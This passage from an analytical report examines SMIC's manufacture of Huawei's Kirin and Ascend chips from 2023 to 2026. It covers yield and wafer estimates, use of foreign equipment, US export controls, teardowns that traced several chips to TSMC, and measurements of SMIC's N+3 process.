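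Allen also put the yield of SMIC's phone chips at 50 to 70 percent. Under the simple formula, a 20 percent yield on the AI chip implies 77 percent on a chip the size of the Kirin 9000S. The difference is small given how rough the figures are, and two things may explain part of it. Defects often cluster, so more large chips escape them than the formula predicts, and phone chips may also fail speed or power tests. A phone-chip yield of 10 or 15 percent would be very hard to reconcile with an AI-chip yield of 20 percent in the same period. The phone-chip yield could still have been very low in 2023, since yields usually improve with practice.

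| Date | Source | Yield | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | unnamed commentators, cited by SemiAnalysis | 10% | not stated |
| September 2023 | Schleich and Reinsch | as low as 15% | difficulty of multi-patterning with DUV |
| September 2023 | SemiAnalysis | about 86% (calculated from 0.14 defects per cm²) | sources in China, chip images, phone tests |
| Autumn 2023 | Allen | about 50% | industry sources |
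| February 2025 | Financial Times | about 40% on AI chips | two anonymous people |
| March 2025 | Allen | 50–70% on phone chips, about 20% on AI chips | unnamed sources |

The 2023 yield figures for the Kirin 9000S range from 10 to 86 percent. None came from factory records outsiders could check. The lowest had the weakest basis because it relied on the general difficulty of DUV lithography, which isn't enough to calculate a specific yield.

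### Counting wafers

Volume estimates had similar problems. Working backwards from sales, analyst Andrew Lu calculated that 40 million processors would take 144,000 wafers, or 24,000 a month for six months, according to TrendForce's *Huawei’s Return to the Market with Kirin 9000S Processor* (2023). He assumed a yield of 80 percent and a chip of 169 square millimetres, well above the 107 that TechInsights measured. At the measured size, a wafer holds about 600 chips, so the same order would need only 83,000 wafers at the same yield, or 14,000 a month. Lu took his result as a sign that SMIC might have much more capacity than people thought, but the smaller chip size considerably weakens that inference.

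SemiAnalysis counted machines instead. It had heard that SMIC's first 7 nm factory would have 15 immersion lithography machines by mid-2024. ASML advertised 330 wafer exposures an hour for its latest model, and SemiAnalysis halved this to be cautious. It also assumed that every wafer needed 60 exposures on these machines, though it thought only about 40 layers were critical:

15 machines × 165 exposures per hour × 720 hours ÷ 60 exposures per wafer ≈ 30,000 wafers per month

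The calculation assumes that the machines run around the clock, which biases the estimate upward. It also covers only lithography, and that limitation turned out to matter more. In December 2024, industry sources told Allen that SMIC had enough immersion machines for 85,000 FinFET wafers a month at its two advanced factories, yet by his account it was making only 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. The shortage was in American machines for etching, depositing films, and inspecting and measuring wafers. Having too few inspection machines also made it harder for SMIC to find defects and improve its yield. Counting ASML's machines, which had attracted most of the political attention, therefore overstated SMIC's output.

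Analysts in 2025 expected capacity to grow rapidly. In June, The National (2025) quoted a forecast from the investment bank Jefferies that SMIC would have nearly 50,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity that year. In September, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gave what it called a conservative figure of 45,000 by the end of the year.

| Date | Source | Wafers per month | What the figure describes |
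|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Lu | 24,000 | amount needed for 40 million phones in six months |
| September 2023 | SemiAnalysis | 30,000, rumoured 50,000 | what the first 7 nm factory could reach after mid-2024 |
| Autumn 2023 | Allen | about 12,000 | 7 nm production at the time |
| March 2025 | Allen | 20,000, with 50,000 planned for the end of 2025 | 7 nm production |
| June 2025 | Jefferies, in The National | nearly 50,000 | advanced capacity during 2025 |
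| September 2025 | SemiAnalysis | 45,000, then 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027 | capacity at 7 nm and below |

Allen and SemiAnalysis disagreed in 2023 partly because Allen was describing current production and SemiAnalysis was describing what the machines could eventually support. Something similar happened in 2025, when The National contrasted the Jefferies forecast with a statement by Jeffrey Kessler, the US official then in charge of export controls, that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. The two are compatible, because SMIC could have had much more capacity than those chips required and used most of it for phones and other products. The Ascend 910C combines two 910B chips, and Allen reported that about three quarters of the assembled units survived packaging. At 16 good chips per wafer, 200,000 finished units need about 33,000 wafers a year, or 2,800 a month.

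### What Huawei's sales showed

The best public evidence of production volume came from Huawei's products. Some experts had thought the Mate 60 Pro might be a one-off (Fortune, 2024), but in April 2024 Huawei released another phone line, the Pura 70, with a newer processor made on the same SMIC process. That November, a person familiar with Huawei's business said the company needed tens of millions of Kirin processors a year for its phones (Fortune, *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI product*, 2024).

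On 13 October 2026, Xu Songyu, a manager in Huawei's chip business, said the company had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026). The Star's *Huawei, once hobbled by US sanctions, passes 100 million Kirin chip milestone* (2026) also reported the figure. This total is an upper limit for phones with N+2 processors, because it may count tablets and laptops. It also includes chips from processes after N+2 and may include some that TSMC made in 2020.

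Huawei averaged about 32 million Kirin products a year in the 37 months after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale. That is close to the 38 million processors a year implied by the production figures Allen published in 2023, and far above the lowest pre-launch forecast of 2 to 4 million phones. The highest forecast was also wrong. Analysts with ties to Huawei's suppliers had told Allen to expect 60 million phones in 2024 alone, most or all with SMIC processors.

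The total also puts a lower limit on the plausible yield. If every chip were the size of the Kirin 9000S, making 100 million working chips would take about 9,000 wafers a month at a 50 percent yield and about 30,000 at 15 percent. Production of 30,000 wafers a month is well above both of Allen's estimates for SMIC's 7 nm output, and would have left little capacity for AI and server chips. A 15 percent yield is possible for the first months but very unlikely for the whole period.

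The 100 million figure is Huawei's own claim, but sales data are consistent with it. According to figures from the market research firm IDC, reported in Xinhua's *Huawei unveils high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026), Huawei led the Chinese phone market in the second quarter of 2026 with a 22.6 percent share, and its shipments grew 19.4 percent from a year earlier.

SMIC could manufacture phone chips at scale. Raimondo's statement may have been accurate when she made it, because three weeks of sales provided little evidence of volume. The doubters were wrong to predict from this lack of evidence that SMIC would not reach volume production. Doubts about AI chips lasted longer, and a 20 percent yield in 2025 gives them some support.

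### The foreign machines

Nobody familiar with the industry doubted that SMIC had used foreign equipment. Industry experts told Allen that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10 percent of the types of advanced machine that a 7 nm factory needs, and that every 7 nm factory in the world relied on American technology. It remained unclear which machines SMIC had used, when it had bought them and whether it had broken the law.

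In October 2023, Bloomberg reported that SMIC had used equipment from ASML, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei’s China-made chip used US gear from Applied Materials and Lam Research*. On 7 March 2024, Koc and Hawkins of Bloomberg reported in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* that SMIC had also used machines from two Californian companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research. SMIC had obtained the American machines before the October 2022 ban, according to The Jakarta Post's *Huawei, SMIC used US tech to make advanced chips, Bloomberg reports* (2024). The March report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, since examining a finished chip does not show which machines made it.

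SemiAnalysis identified ASML's NXT:1980i series as the likely lithography machine, the type TSMC had used to expand its first 7 nm process to more than 100,000 wafers a month. In September 2023 China could still import these machines and have them serviced. SemiAnalysis argued that the lithography restrictions of the time were therefore "meaningless" for preventing 7 nm production.

The US rule on foreign products made with American technology restricted production for Huawei no matter when a foundry had bought its machines. Allen therefore thought SMIC's work for Huawei appeared to break US law.

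Claims that SMIC kept obtaining restricted equipment after October 2022 are harder to assess. SemiAnalysis wrote that SMIC bought machines for its 28 nm factories and used them for 7 nm, which is technically plausible because most of the equipment works for both. One of Allen's sources called the illegal diversion of materials and spare parts "rampant". Others told him that rumours of complete machines being diverted were entirely false, and that third parties, not the American manufacturers, were diverting the parts. Allen had no proof either way.

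SMIC also had legal suppliers. China imported $5.0 billion of chipmaking equipment, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Sources told Allen that South Korean firms were providing spare parts and maintenance. This helps explain why the October 2022 rules did not degrade SMIC's advanced factories as intended.

### How Washington responded

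The discovery prompted an inquiry by the Commerce Department, which said in September 2023 that it was seeking information on the "character and composition" of the chip. Kendler gave lawmakers some of the department's findings later that year. On 4 October, Raimondo told a Senate committee that reports of the chip were "incredibly disturbing" and that the government needed "different tools" to enforce its controls.

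The US government tightened the October 2022 controls in October 2023 and again in December 2024, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. The evidence that the October 2023 rules were a response to the phone is weak. Lim was already reporting on 6 October that Washington was expected to expand its controls on chip sales to China within weeks. The government also had a separate reason to tighten the controls, because the American chip designer Nvidia had responded to the 2022 limits with modified AI chips that it could still sell in China. The phone may have added urgency or influenced the equipment provisions, but it was probably not why the government began revising the rules.

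Washington had secured Japanese and Dutch commitments to equipment controls in 2023 before the phone's launch, so the controls were not a response to it. The Dutch controls allowed ASML to complete deliveries until 1 January 2024 if it already had licences for them.

A restriction on SMIC's most advanced factory is more clearly connected to the discovery. Free Malaysia Today's *Probe finds Huawei, SMIC used US tech to make advanced chips* (2024) reported in March that the US had singled out SMIC after it made the phone's chip and blocked imports to the factory. The October 2022 rules had already required a licence for almost any American item sent there, so the new step probably closed remaining exceptions. The later measures are harder to link to one phone. By December 2024 US officials were also worried about Huawei's AI chips, and in March 2025 the Trump administration blacklisted dozens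 more Chinese entities.

Rules for individual factories could be evaded if the factories shared wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* described two SMIC buildings joined by an automated overhead track that can carry wafers between them. The US had put one building on the Entity List, but the other could still import equipment for older processes. SemiAnalysis regarded them as effectively one factory, though it had no direct evidence of what moved along the track.

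According to Allen's sources, SMIC also obtained American equipment from two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, which had bought it after assuring suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm. The two companies lacked enough customers to use all their equipment, so they sold some to SMIC in a deal negotiated in late 2024 and completed in early 2025. Machines from a Huawei factory in Dongguan went to SMIC as well. The same sources said these additions ended the immediate shortage of American equipment at SMIC's 7 nm factory and made the target of 50,000 wafers a month possible.

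## 2024 and 2025: teardowns that corrected wrong beliefs about Chinese chips

After the Mate 60 Pro, many outsiders went from underestimating SMIC to overestimating it. They credited SMIC with chips that TSMC had made, or expected a 5 nm process in Huawei products that still used N+2. TechInsights corrected most of these errors by cutting the chips open.

| Product and chip | Common belief | TechInsights' finding | Made public | How long the belief lasted |
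|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qingyun L540 laptop, Kirin 9006C | SMIC 5 nm | TSMC 5 nm, packaged in 2020 | 5 January 2024 | weeks |
| Pura 70 Ultra phone, Kirin 9010 | no settled belief | SMIC N+2 | late April 2024 | about a week of uncertainty |
| Ascend 910B AI chip | SMIC, 7 nm class | TSMC | 22 October 2024 | 14 months or more |
| Mate 70 Pro+ phone, Kirin 9020 | SMIC 5 nm | SMIC N+2 | by 12 December 2024 | at least 20 weeks |
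| MateBook Fold laptop, Kirin X90 | SMIC N+3, described as 5 nm | SMIC N+2 | 23 June 2025 | about a month |
| Ascend 910C AI chip | made in China | TSMC | 3 October 2025 | more than five months |

### The laptop with a chip from 2020

Huawei released the Qingyun L540 laptop in late 2023, months after the Mate 60 Pro. Huawei's website listed the laptop's processor, the Kirin 9006C, as a 5 nm chip with a top speed of 3.13 GHz, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Huawei*. Some industry experts speculated that SMIC had found a way to make 5 nm chips despite the sanctions.

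TechInsights took the laptop apart for Bloomberg News and found a TSMC chip, as Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Teardown Shows 5nm Chip Made in Taiwan, Not China* (2024) reported on 5 January. The chip matched the 2020 Kirin 9000, and its package dated from August 2020, just before TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. TechInsights called its first look at the chip the quickest turnaround in the team's history. SMIC's shares fell 2 percent in Hong Kong, according to the trade journal AJOT. Some investors had probably believed the rumour that the chip was made in China, though such a small fall could have had other causes.

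Huawei's "5 nm" description was accurate. The mistake was assuming that a chip in a new Huawei laptop had to be new and made in China. The chip's published speed of 3.13 GHz was already a hint that it wasn't, because it matched the top speed of the Kirin 9000, while the SMIC-made Kirin 9000S reached only 2.62 GHz.

### Three more processors on N+2

Reports in 2024 suggesting that Huawei would move to 5 nm as early as that year worried officials in Washington, according to *Huawei's new Mate 70 phone shows its chip advances are stalling* (Savov and Wu, 2024). The Pura 70 phones, released in April, gave analysts an early chance to check those reports. About a week after the launch, TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9010 Powers the Huawei Pura 70 Ultra* identified the process as N+2 with high confidence. Hutcheson told the South China Morning Post that the chip was "slightly better" than the Kirin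 9000S.

iFixit's *Huawei's Kirin 9010 Is a Reality Check for China's Semiconductor Ambitions* treated the chip as a sign of limited progress, while Evertiq's *New Huawei phones feature SMIC's newest 7nm chips* called it evidence that China's chipmaking was accelerating. Evertiq's reading is hard to defend, because phones with N+2 chips had already been on sale for eight months.

By July 2024, people expected the Mate 70, Huawei's next flagship phone, to have a "Kirin 9100" made on an SMIC 5 nm process, although TrendForce's *Huawei's Mate 70 Will Reportedly Use a Kirin SoC* (2024) was already citing a report that the chip would stay at 7 nm. The phone instead contained the Kirin 9020. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* reported that this chip had a changed floorplan but used the same N+2 process.

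Huawei improved the Kirin 9020 partly by making it larger. Savov and Wu wrote that the die was 15 percent larger than the previous year's, probably referring to the Kirin 9010. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei sticks to 7nm for latest processor as China's chip advancements stall* gives the area as 136.6 square millimetres, which is 28 percent more than the Kirin 9000S's 107. At 0.24 defects per square centimetre, the density implied by Allen's yield estimate for AI chips, a wafer would produce about 330 working chips the size of the Kirin 9020, compared with about 460 the size of the 9000S.

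The rumour came back in May 2025, when Huawei launched the MateBook Fold laptop with a processor called the Kirin X90. The Standard described widespread speculation that Huawei would use N+3, which people in the industry called a 5 nm equivalent. The headline of PhoneArena's *China's SMIC may have used older lithography gear* already referred to a "new 5nm chip". On 23 June, TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) reported that the chip was another N+2 design. The rumour was also wrong to equate N+3 with 5 nm. TechInsights still used that label in June but later placed N+3 in the 7 nm class.

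TechInsights inferred from the X90 that SMIC had probably not yet achieved a 5 nm-equivalent process that it could run at scale. Less than six months later, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified SMIC's N+3 process in a phone processor, the Kirin 9030. Advanced processes typically spend a year or two in risk production, so SMIC was probably already running N+3 when TechInsights examined the X90. A teardown cannot rule out a newer process that has not yet reached a product.

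### TSMC silicon in Huawei's AI chips

The error about Huawei's AI chips lasted much longer. The Ascend 910B, a data-centre chip, appeared in servers as early as 2022 and became widely known in 2023. The Chinese company iFlytek announced a server with it that August, and the internet company Baidu ordered more than 1,000 of the chips that year, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). TSMC had officially stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, so outsiders assumed that SMIC made the 910B.

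Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* offered apparent technical evidence for this assumption by comparing die photographs of the 910B and the older Ascend 910, which TSMC had made on N7+. The 910B's die measured 666 square millimetres, up from 456, although it appeared to have only 25 processing cores instead of 32. The article presented the larger size as a sign of a less dense process, probably SMIC's N+1, and described a major enlargement of the cores as unlikely.

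In 2024 TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card for servers, and ground down its processor for analysis, according to heise online's *Surprise*. On 22 October, Bloomberg was the first to report that TSMC had made the chip, citing anonymous people familiar with the teardown. TechInsights declined to comment.

With TSMC as the manufacturer, the process explains only part of the increase in die size. TSMC announced that N7+ was 15 to 20 percent denser than its original 7 nm process, so moving the old design back to that process would have produced a die of at most about 550 square millimetres. The rest of the growth had to come from the design, and mainly from the cause that Tom's Hardware had thought unlikely.

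According to a source quoted in The Japan Times (2024), TechInsights told TSMC about its finding before publishing it, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department about two weeks before the news broke. *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* (Tom's Hardware) instead places the notification only after TechInsights had published.

TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei said it had not made chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect, and that it had "never launched the 910B chip". Heise listed three possible explanations:

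- Huawei was using chips that it had bought by 2020 and stored.
- TSMC was still making chips for Huawei, directly or through other companies.
- SMIC could copy TSMC's technology more precisely than anyone had thought.

Measurements could help test the third explanation, because SMIC's known processes differ from TSMC's. They were less useful for choosing between the other two, which required evidence about orders, because TSMC chips made on the same process in 2020 and 2023 would have the same dimensions. According to TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024), Reuters reported a week after the finding that Huawei had ordered through the Chinese chip designer Sophgo, which denied any connection with Huawei. In March 2025 government officials told Allen at CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies for Huawei's shell companies.

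Heise had doubted that an intermediary could place such an order without TSMC recognising the chip, unless the 910B was an extensive redesign of the 910, which the die photographs suggest it was. TSMC stopped shipping to the intermediaries and began an internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, so the teardown helped to close a supply route.

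Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an April article for SemiAnalysis, that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and that every one contained TSMC dies. They wrote that many people still wrongly believed the two-die 910C, Huawei's next AI chip, was made in China.

TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August that it had received a 910C and finished its first analyses. On 3 October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies and older memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix in multiple samples. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not one made more recently. The 910C was therefore not evidence of an advance at SMIC or, on TSMC's account,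 of a new leak.

### Why AI chips are harder to obtain

TechInsights could buy a Mate 60 Pro within days because Huawei was selling it to the public, but Huawei sells its AI chips to a small number of large customers. The first 910C samples went to big Chinese server companies and internet firms, and TrendForce named ByteDance, Baidu and China Mobile among the prospective buyers. The chips are kept in servers inside guarded buildings, and a customer who passed one to a foreign laboratory might lose access to a scarce product.

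Laboratories also have less public information about AI chips. Heise found no official documentation for the 910B or the Atlas card, so outsiders could not check whether a card sold under that name was typical. AI chips are expensive to destroy, too. Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that one of Huawei's 2026 AI chips costs about $20,000, roughly 20 times the price of a Mate 60 Pro.

A laboratory can draw only limited conclusions from a few samples, especially if a product has two suppliers. If SMIC made the dies for 30 percent of all 910Bs, a laboratory that bought five at random would still have a 17 percent chance (0.7^5) of getting only TSMC dies. Ten TSMC results in a row would rule out an SMIC share above about 26 percent at 95 percent confidence. Real samples are less informative than random ones because cards from one reseller may come from the same production batch. The teardowns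 are good evidence that TSMC dies were common, but they do not show that SMIC made none.

### Revising SMIC's AI-chip output

Within days of the October 2024 finding, SemiAnalysis wrote that Huawei had obtained "thousands" of wafers through Sophgo and other firms, a low volume compared with the tens of thousands of Ascend wafers it believed SMIC had produced. Less than six months later, Patel and colleagues wrote for the same firm that TSMC had made the vast majority of the 910B and 910C chips. They estimated that Huawei had bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo and that TSMC had provided 2.9 million dies. The think tank IFP put the number of dies at over three million, but its figure covers Chinese AI firms in general.

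The SemiAnalysis figures are plausible together. If each wafer cost $10,000, the price Allen used for TSMC's 7 nm wafers, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. At about 80 dies per wafer, that is 4 million dies, so 2.9 million would be a yield of 73 percent. That is high for such a large chip, but a somewhat lower wafer price or counting partly defective dies would explain it.

A stock of this size could have covered Huawei's entire AI-chip output for two years. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Counting two dies for each 910C and one for every other chip, and treating all the 2024 chips as 910Bs:

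507,000 + (2 × 653,000) + 152,000 ≈ 2.0 million dies

If a quarter of the dies were lost in packaging, the total would be about 2.6 million, still below 2.9 million. Huawei's Ascend shipments therefore don't establish a minimum for SMIC's contribution. An analyst who assumed that SMIC made every 910B shipped in 2024 would have calculated, using Allen's figure of 16 good dies per wafer, that SMIC was using about 2,600 wafers a month for them, but the real number could have been far lower.

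This doesn't mean that SMIC couldn't make the chips. SemiAnalysis noted that SMIC devoted relatively little of its capacity to AI chips because smaller phone chips made better business sense at its yields. It forecast that SMIC would produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei had the memory to use. The teardowns did not confirm this forecast.

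The split between suppliers might also partly explain why SemiAnalysis considered Jeffrey Kessler's figure of 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025 far too low. If Kessler meant only chips with dies made in China, the two estimates would be much closer.

Epoch AI reports that the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres instead of two of about 665, probably because Huawei expects to depend much more on SMIC and wants better yields. At 0.24 defects per square centimetre, the smaller dies would raise the yield from 20 to 38 percent. More of them also fit on a wafer, so the number of good dies per wafer would rise from 16 to about 55.

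### What identifies a chip

The Kirin brand doesn't identify the foundry, since TSMC made the Kirin 9000 and 9006C, while SMIC made the 9000S, 9010, 9020 and X90. Part numbers don't either, because the TSMC-made Kirin 9000 and the SMIC-made 9000S and 9010 are all marked Hi36A0. The laptop's launch date misled people because its chip was more than three years old. Huawei designed every chip in the table and sold it in China, so those facts don't distinguish the foundries.

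Dimensions are much harder to misread. If a laboratory averages over many gates, the measuring error is far smaller than the differences in gate pitch among N+2, TSMC's 7 nm process and TSMC's 5 nm process. Die photographs and die areas are weaker evidence, as the 910B showed, because a designer can make a chip larger on any process.

Dimensions alone might not distinguish two foundries with nearly identical processes. TechInsights had found similarities between SMIC's and TSMC's 7 nm technology in 2022, which made heise's third explanation worth considering. It therefore helped that the laboratory had earlier chips from both foundries to compare.

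### How stockpiles distort estimates

Stockpiled chips can make a country's current capability look better than it is. In the laptop's case, they made the technology look more advanced, because Huawei could sell a 5 nm product in 2023 although no Chinese foundry had made the chip. With the Ascend chips, they made the volume look larger, because outsiders usually see only a company's total sales, which combine what its suppliers made that year with what it took out of storage.

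Huawei also stockpiled memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor, and China could make very little of it. When the US announced HBM restrictions on 2 December 2024, it gave companies until the end of the month to comply fully. SemiAnalysis estimates that China obtained 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, and that Samsung shipped 7 million of them between the announcement and the deadline. Even an Ascend chip with SMIC dies could therefore depend on foreign memory that Huawei could not easily replace.

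Huawei's output after the stock runs out is hard to predict. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to last no more than nine months and the foreign HBM to run short by the end of the year. It thought Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, far fewer than in 2025. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 1.5 million Ascend chips. Half of them are a version of the Ascend 950 with half the 910C's memory bandwidth, which Huawei appears to have designed around more readily available memory. About another third use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, so that total still overstates what China could produce without foreign memory.

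## December 2025 to late 2026: the N+3 process, stacked chips and access for laboratories

Rumours in May 2025 wrongly claimed that a Huawei laptop used a chip made with SMIC's N+3 process. Such a chip went on sale six months later, when Huawei launched the Mate 80 phones on 25 November. Observers had spent months guessing whether the new flagship processor, the Kirin 9030, would be a 5 nm chip, a 6 nm chip or an improved N+2 design. On 11 December TechInsights announced that the processor in a Mate 80 Pro Max was made with N+3. It described N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm-class technology that remained "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

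Only subscribers received the measurements, and the free summaries could be interpreted in different ways. A week after the announcement, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as approaching the 5 nm class. In January, TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC 7nm N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Series Floorplan* (2026) called the process "7nm" in its title. These descriptions can both be right, since the first refers to speed and the second to dimensions. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026), published on 13 March, gave the full study of the chip's structures and materials. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* later reconstructed the manufacturing steps and the complete set of masks.

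### The measurements

The first detailed public figures came from a second laboratory on 14 June 2026, when Ahmad and Wagner published teardowns of the Kirin 9030 and the Helio G99 for SemiAnalysis. The Helio G99 is a budget phone chip that TSMC makes on N6. N+3 and N6 have similar dimensions, but TSMC can use EUV machines for N6 and SMIC has none. The N+2 column repeats the values derived earlier from the same teardown.

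| Dimension | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | – | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Gate pitch | about 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Standard-cell height (densest cells) | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Smallest metal pitch (local layer) | about 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| Metal pitch, first layer above | about 42 nm | 38 nm | about 57 nm |
| Metal pitch, second layer above | about 42 nm | 40 nm | about 40 nm |
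| Logic density (million transistors per mm²) | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

A cell's area is proportional to its height times the gate pitch, so the shrink from N+2 to N+3 is:

(228 × 57) ÷ (252 × 63) ≈ 0.82

Cell height and gate pitch each shrank by 9.5 percent, so the same circuit takes 18 percent less area and transistor density is 22 percent higher.

N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, and both separate neighbouring cells with a single dummy gate, so SMIC's 5 percent density advantage comes entirely from its shorter cells. SMIC shortened them by placing the electrical contact to the gate directly above the working part of the transistor, while TSMC places it to one side in N6. Ahmad and Wagner found only one type of logic cell in the Kirin, with two fins per transistor. TSMC also offers a larger three-fin cell on N6 for circuits that have to be fast, an option Huawei apparently lacked.

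The shrink is visible in the layout of the Kirin 9030, whose middle-sized CPU cores are about 22 percent smaller than the nearly identical cores in the Kirin 9020. That reduction is slightly more than the process alone would explain. The whole chip still measures about 140 square millimetres, almost the same as the 9020, so comparing die areas alone would not have revealed the new process. Huawei used the freed space for a fourth middle core, two more graphics units and larger caches.

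N+3's density is a little under halfway between that of N+2 and that of TSMC's N5, which has 138 million transistors per square millimetre. It could fairly be called "6 nm" informally, but not "5 nm". The absolute dimensions are approximate because Ahmad and Wagner took them from a few cuts. The only memory cell they measured directly was a larger type, with eight transistors instead of six and an area of 0.0463 square micrometres.

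### A finer wire than Intel's

N+3's metal pitch is 32.5 nm, smaller than the 36 nm of Intel's 18A, the process used for Panther Lake processors. Ahmad and Wagner raised this comparison as a question in their headline, but they also called it cherry-picked because it covers only the lowest wiring layer, which connects transistors inside a single cell.

In N+3, the finer pitch lets five of these local wires fit between a cell's two power lines, compared with four in N+2 and N6, even though the cell is shorter. The number of cells that fit on the chip depends on the cell height and the gate pitch, not directly on the wire pitch.

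Intel has less need for fine local wires because 18A delivers power from the back of the wafer, leaving the wiring on the front free for signals. 18A also supports a 32 nm pitch, but Panther Lake mostly uses larger, faster cells that do not require it. With its densest cells, 18A fits roughly 180 million transistors into a square millimetre, about 60 percent more than N+3. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* wrongly reported the 10 percent tighter pitch as a 10 percent higher transistor density than Panther Lake's.

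The 32.5 nm pitch is also expensive to make. DUV double patterning reaches only about 38 nm, so SMIC had to use quadruple patterning for these wires, while double patterning is enough for N6. SMIC therefore matched N6's density with a process that needs more steps and tolerates less error. Ahmad and Wagner found traces of quadruple patterning in their cross-sections, where the wire widths alternated between 21.5 and 24 nm and the trenches that hold the wires narrowed towards the bottom more than those in the layers above.

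They thought SMIC could take the same approach one step further. A hypothetical N+4 with a cell height of 198 nm and a gate pitch of 54 nm would reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, equal to N5, without EUV. It would probably need quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer. They expected this step to take longer and cost more than the one from N+2 to N+3.

### What the performance tests showed

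N+3's density did not bring comparable speed or efficiency. The Kirin 9030's largest CPU core drew 4.5 watts in tests that Ahmad and Wagner collected. One of Apple's low-power cores drew 1 watt and was 20 percent faster at integer calculations, so it did more than five times as much work per watt. Apple's M1, a 2020 design, was 57 percent faster than the Kirin at similar power.

The comparison with the Kirin 9020 was better but uneven. The smallest cores became 45 percent more efficient at integer work. The middle cores got faster, but their power use rose more than their speed, making them 7 percent less efficient at the same task. Graphics performance rose by 70 to 79 percent, mostly because Huawei used six graphics units instead of four and ran them at higher clock speeds. Even so, the newest processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek were 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast in the same two graphics tests.

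These results depend on both SMIC's process and Huawei's designs. At equal clock speed, the largest core performs about as well as a design that Arm released in 2021, so it would trail Apple's newest cores on any process. A comparison of N+3 with N6 that isolated the process would need the same core made on both, and no such chip is known. The tests are good evidence of how far Huawei's phones were behind, but they do not show how much of the gap SMIC's process caused.

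### Huawei publishes its plans

Huawei had put the Mate 60 Pro on sale in 2023 without naming its processor, but it announced its next processor months in advance, on 25 May 2026, in a keynote by its semiconductor head, He Tingbo, at a circuits conference in Shanghai. According to Huawei (2026), the Kirin chips due that autumn would be the first with a new architecture called LogicFolding. The company expected its high-end chips to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

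*A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems* (He, 2026), posted the same day, listed a processor for each year to 2029, with the main core's clock speed rising from 3.1 to 4 GHz. The 2026 and 2027 models already existed as physical chips. LogicFolding was to reach Huawei's Ascend AI chips around 2030. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* also reported this plan, based on the paper's updated version of 3 July.

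Huawei presented all this as a response to its lack of EUV machines. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) says that shrinking past the 7 nm node requires EUV. Ahmad and Wagner's sketch of N+4 suggests that this claim is too strong, although the remaining steps may cost more than they are worth to Huawei.

LogicFolding splits a circuit between two stacked layers of transistors. Some signals that would travel hundreds of micrometres through thin wires in a flat chip can instead drop a few micrometres to the other layer, which takes less time and energy. Hybrid bonding connects the layers. A machine aligns two finished wafers face to face, presses them together and heats them. Their insulating surfaces fuse, and copper pads on each side expand until they join.

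The pads have to be very close together, or signals lose the time saved by stacking when they travel sideways to reach them. He wrote that some of the most advanced stacked logic chips on sale have connections about 10 micrometres apart. Huawei's 2026 processor reduced the spacing to 1.5 micrometres and has about 50 million connections, of which 10 to 15 percent carry signals. The spacing in its 2027 processor is already down to 1 micrometre.

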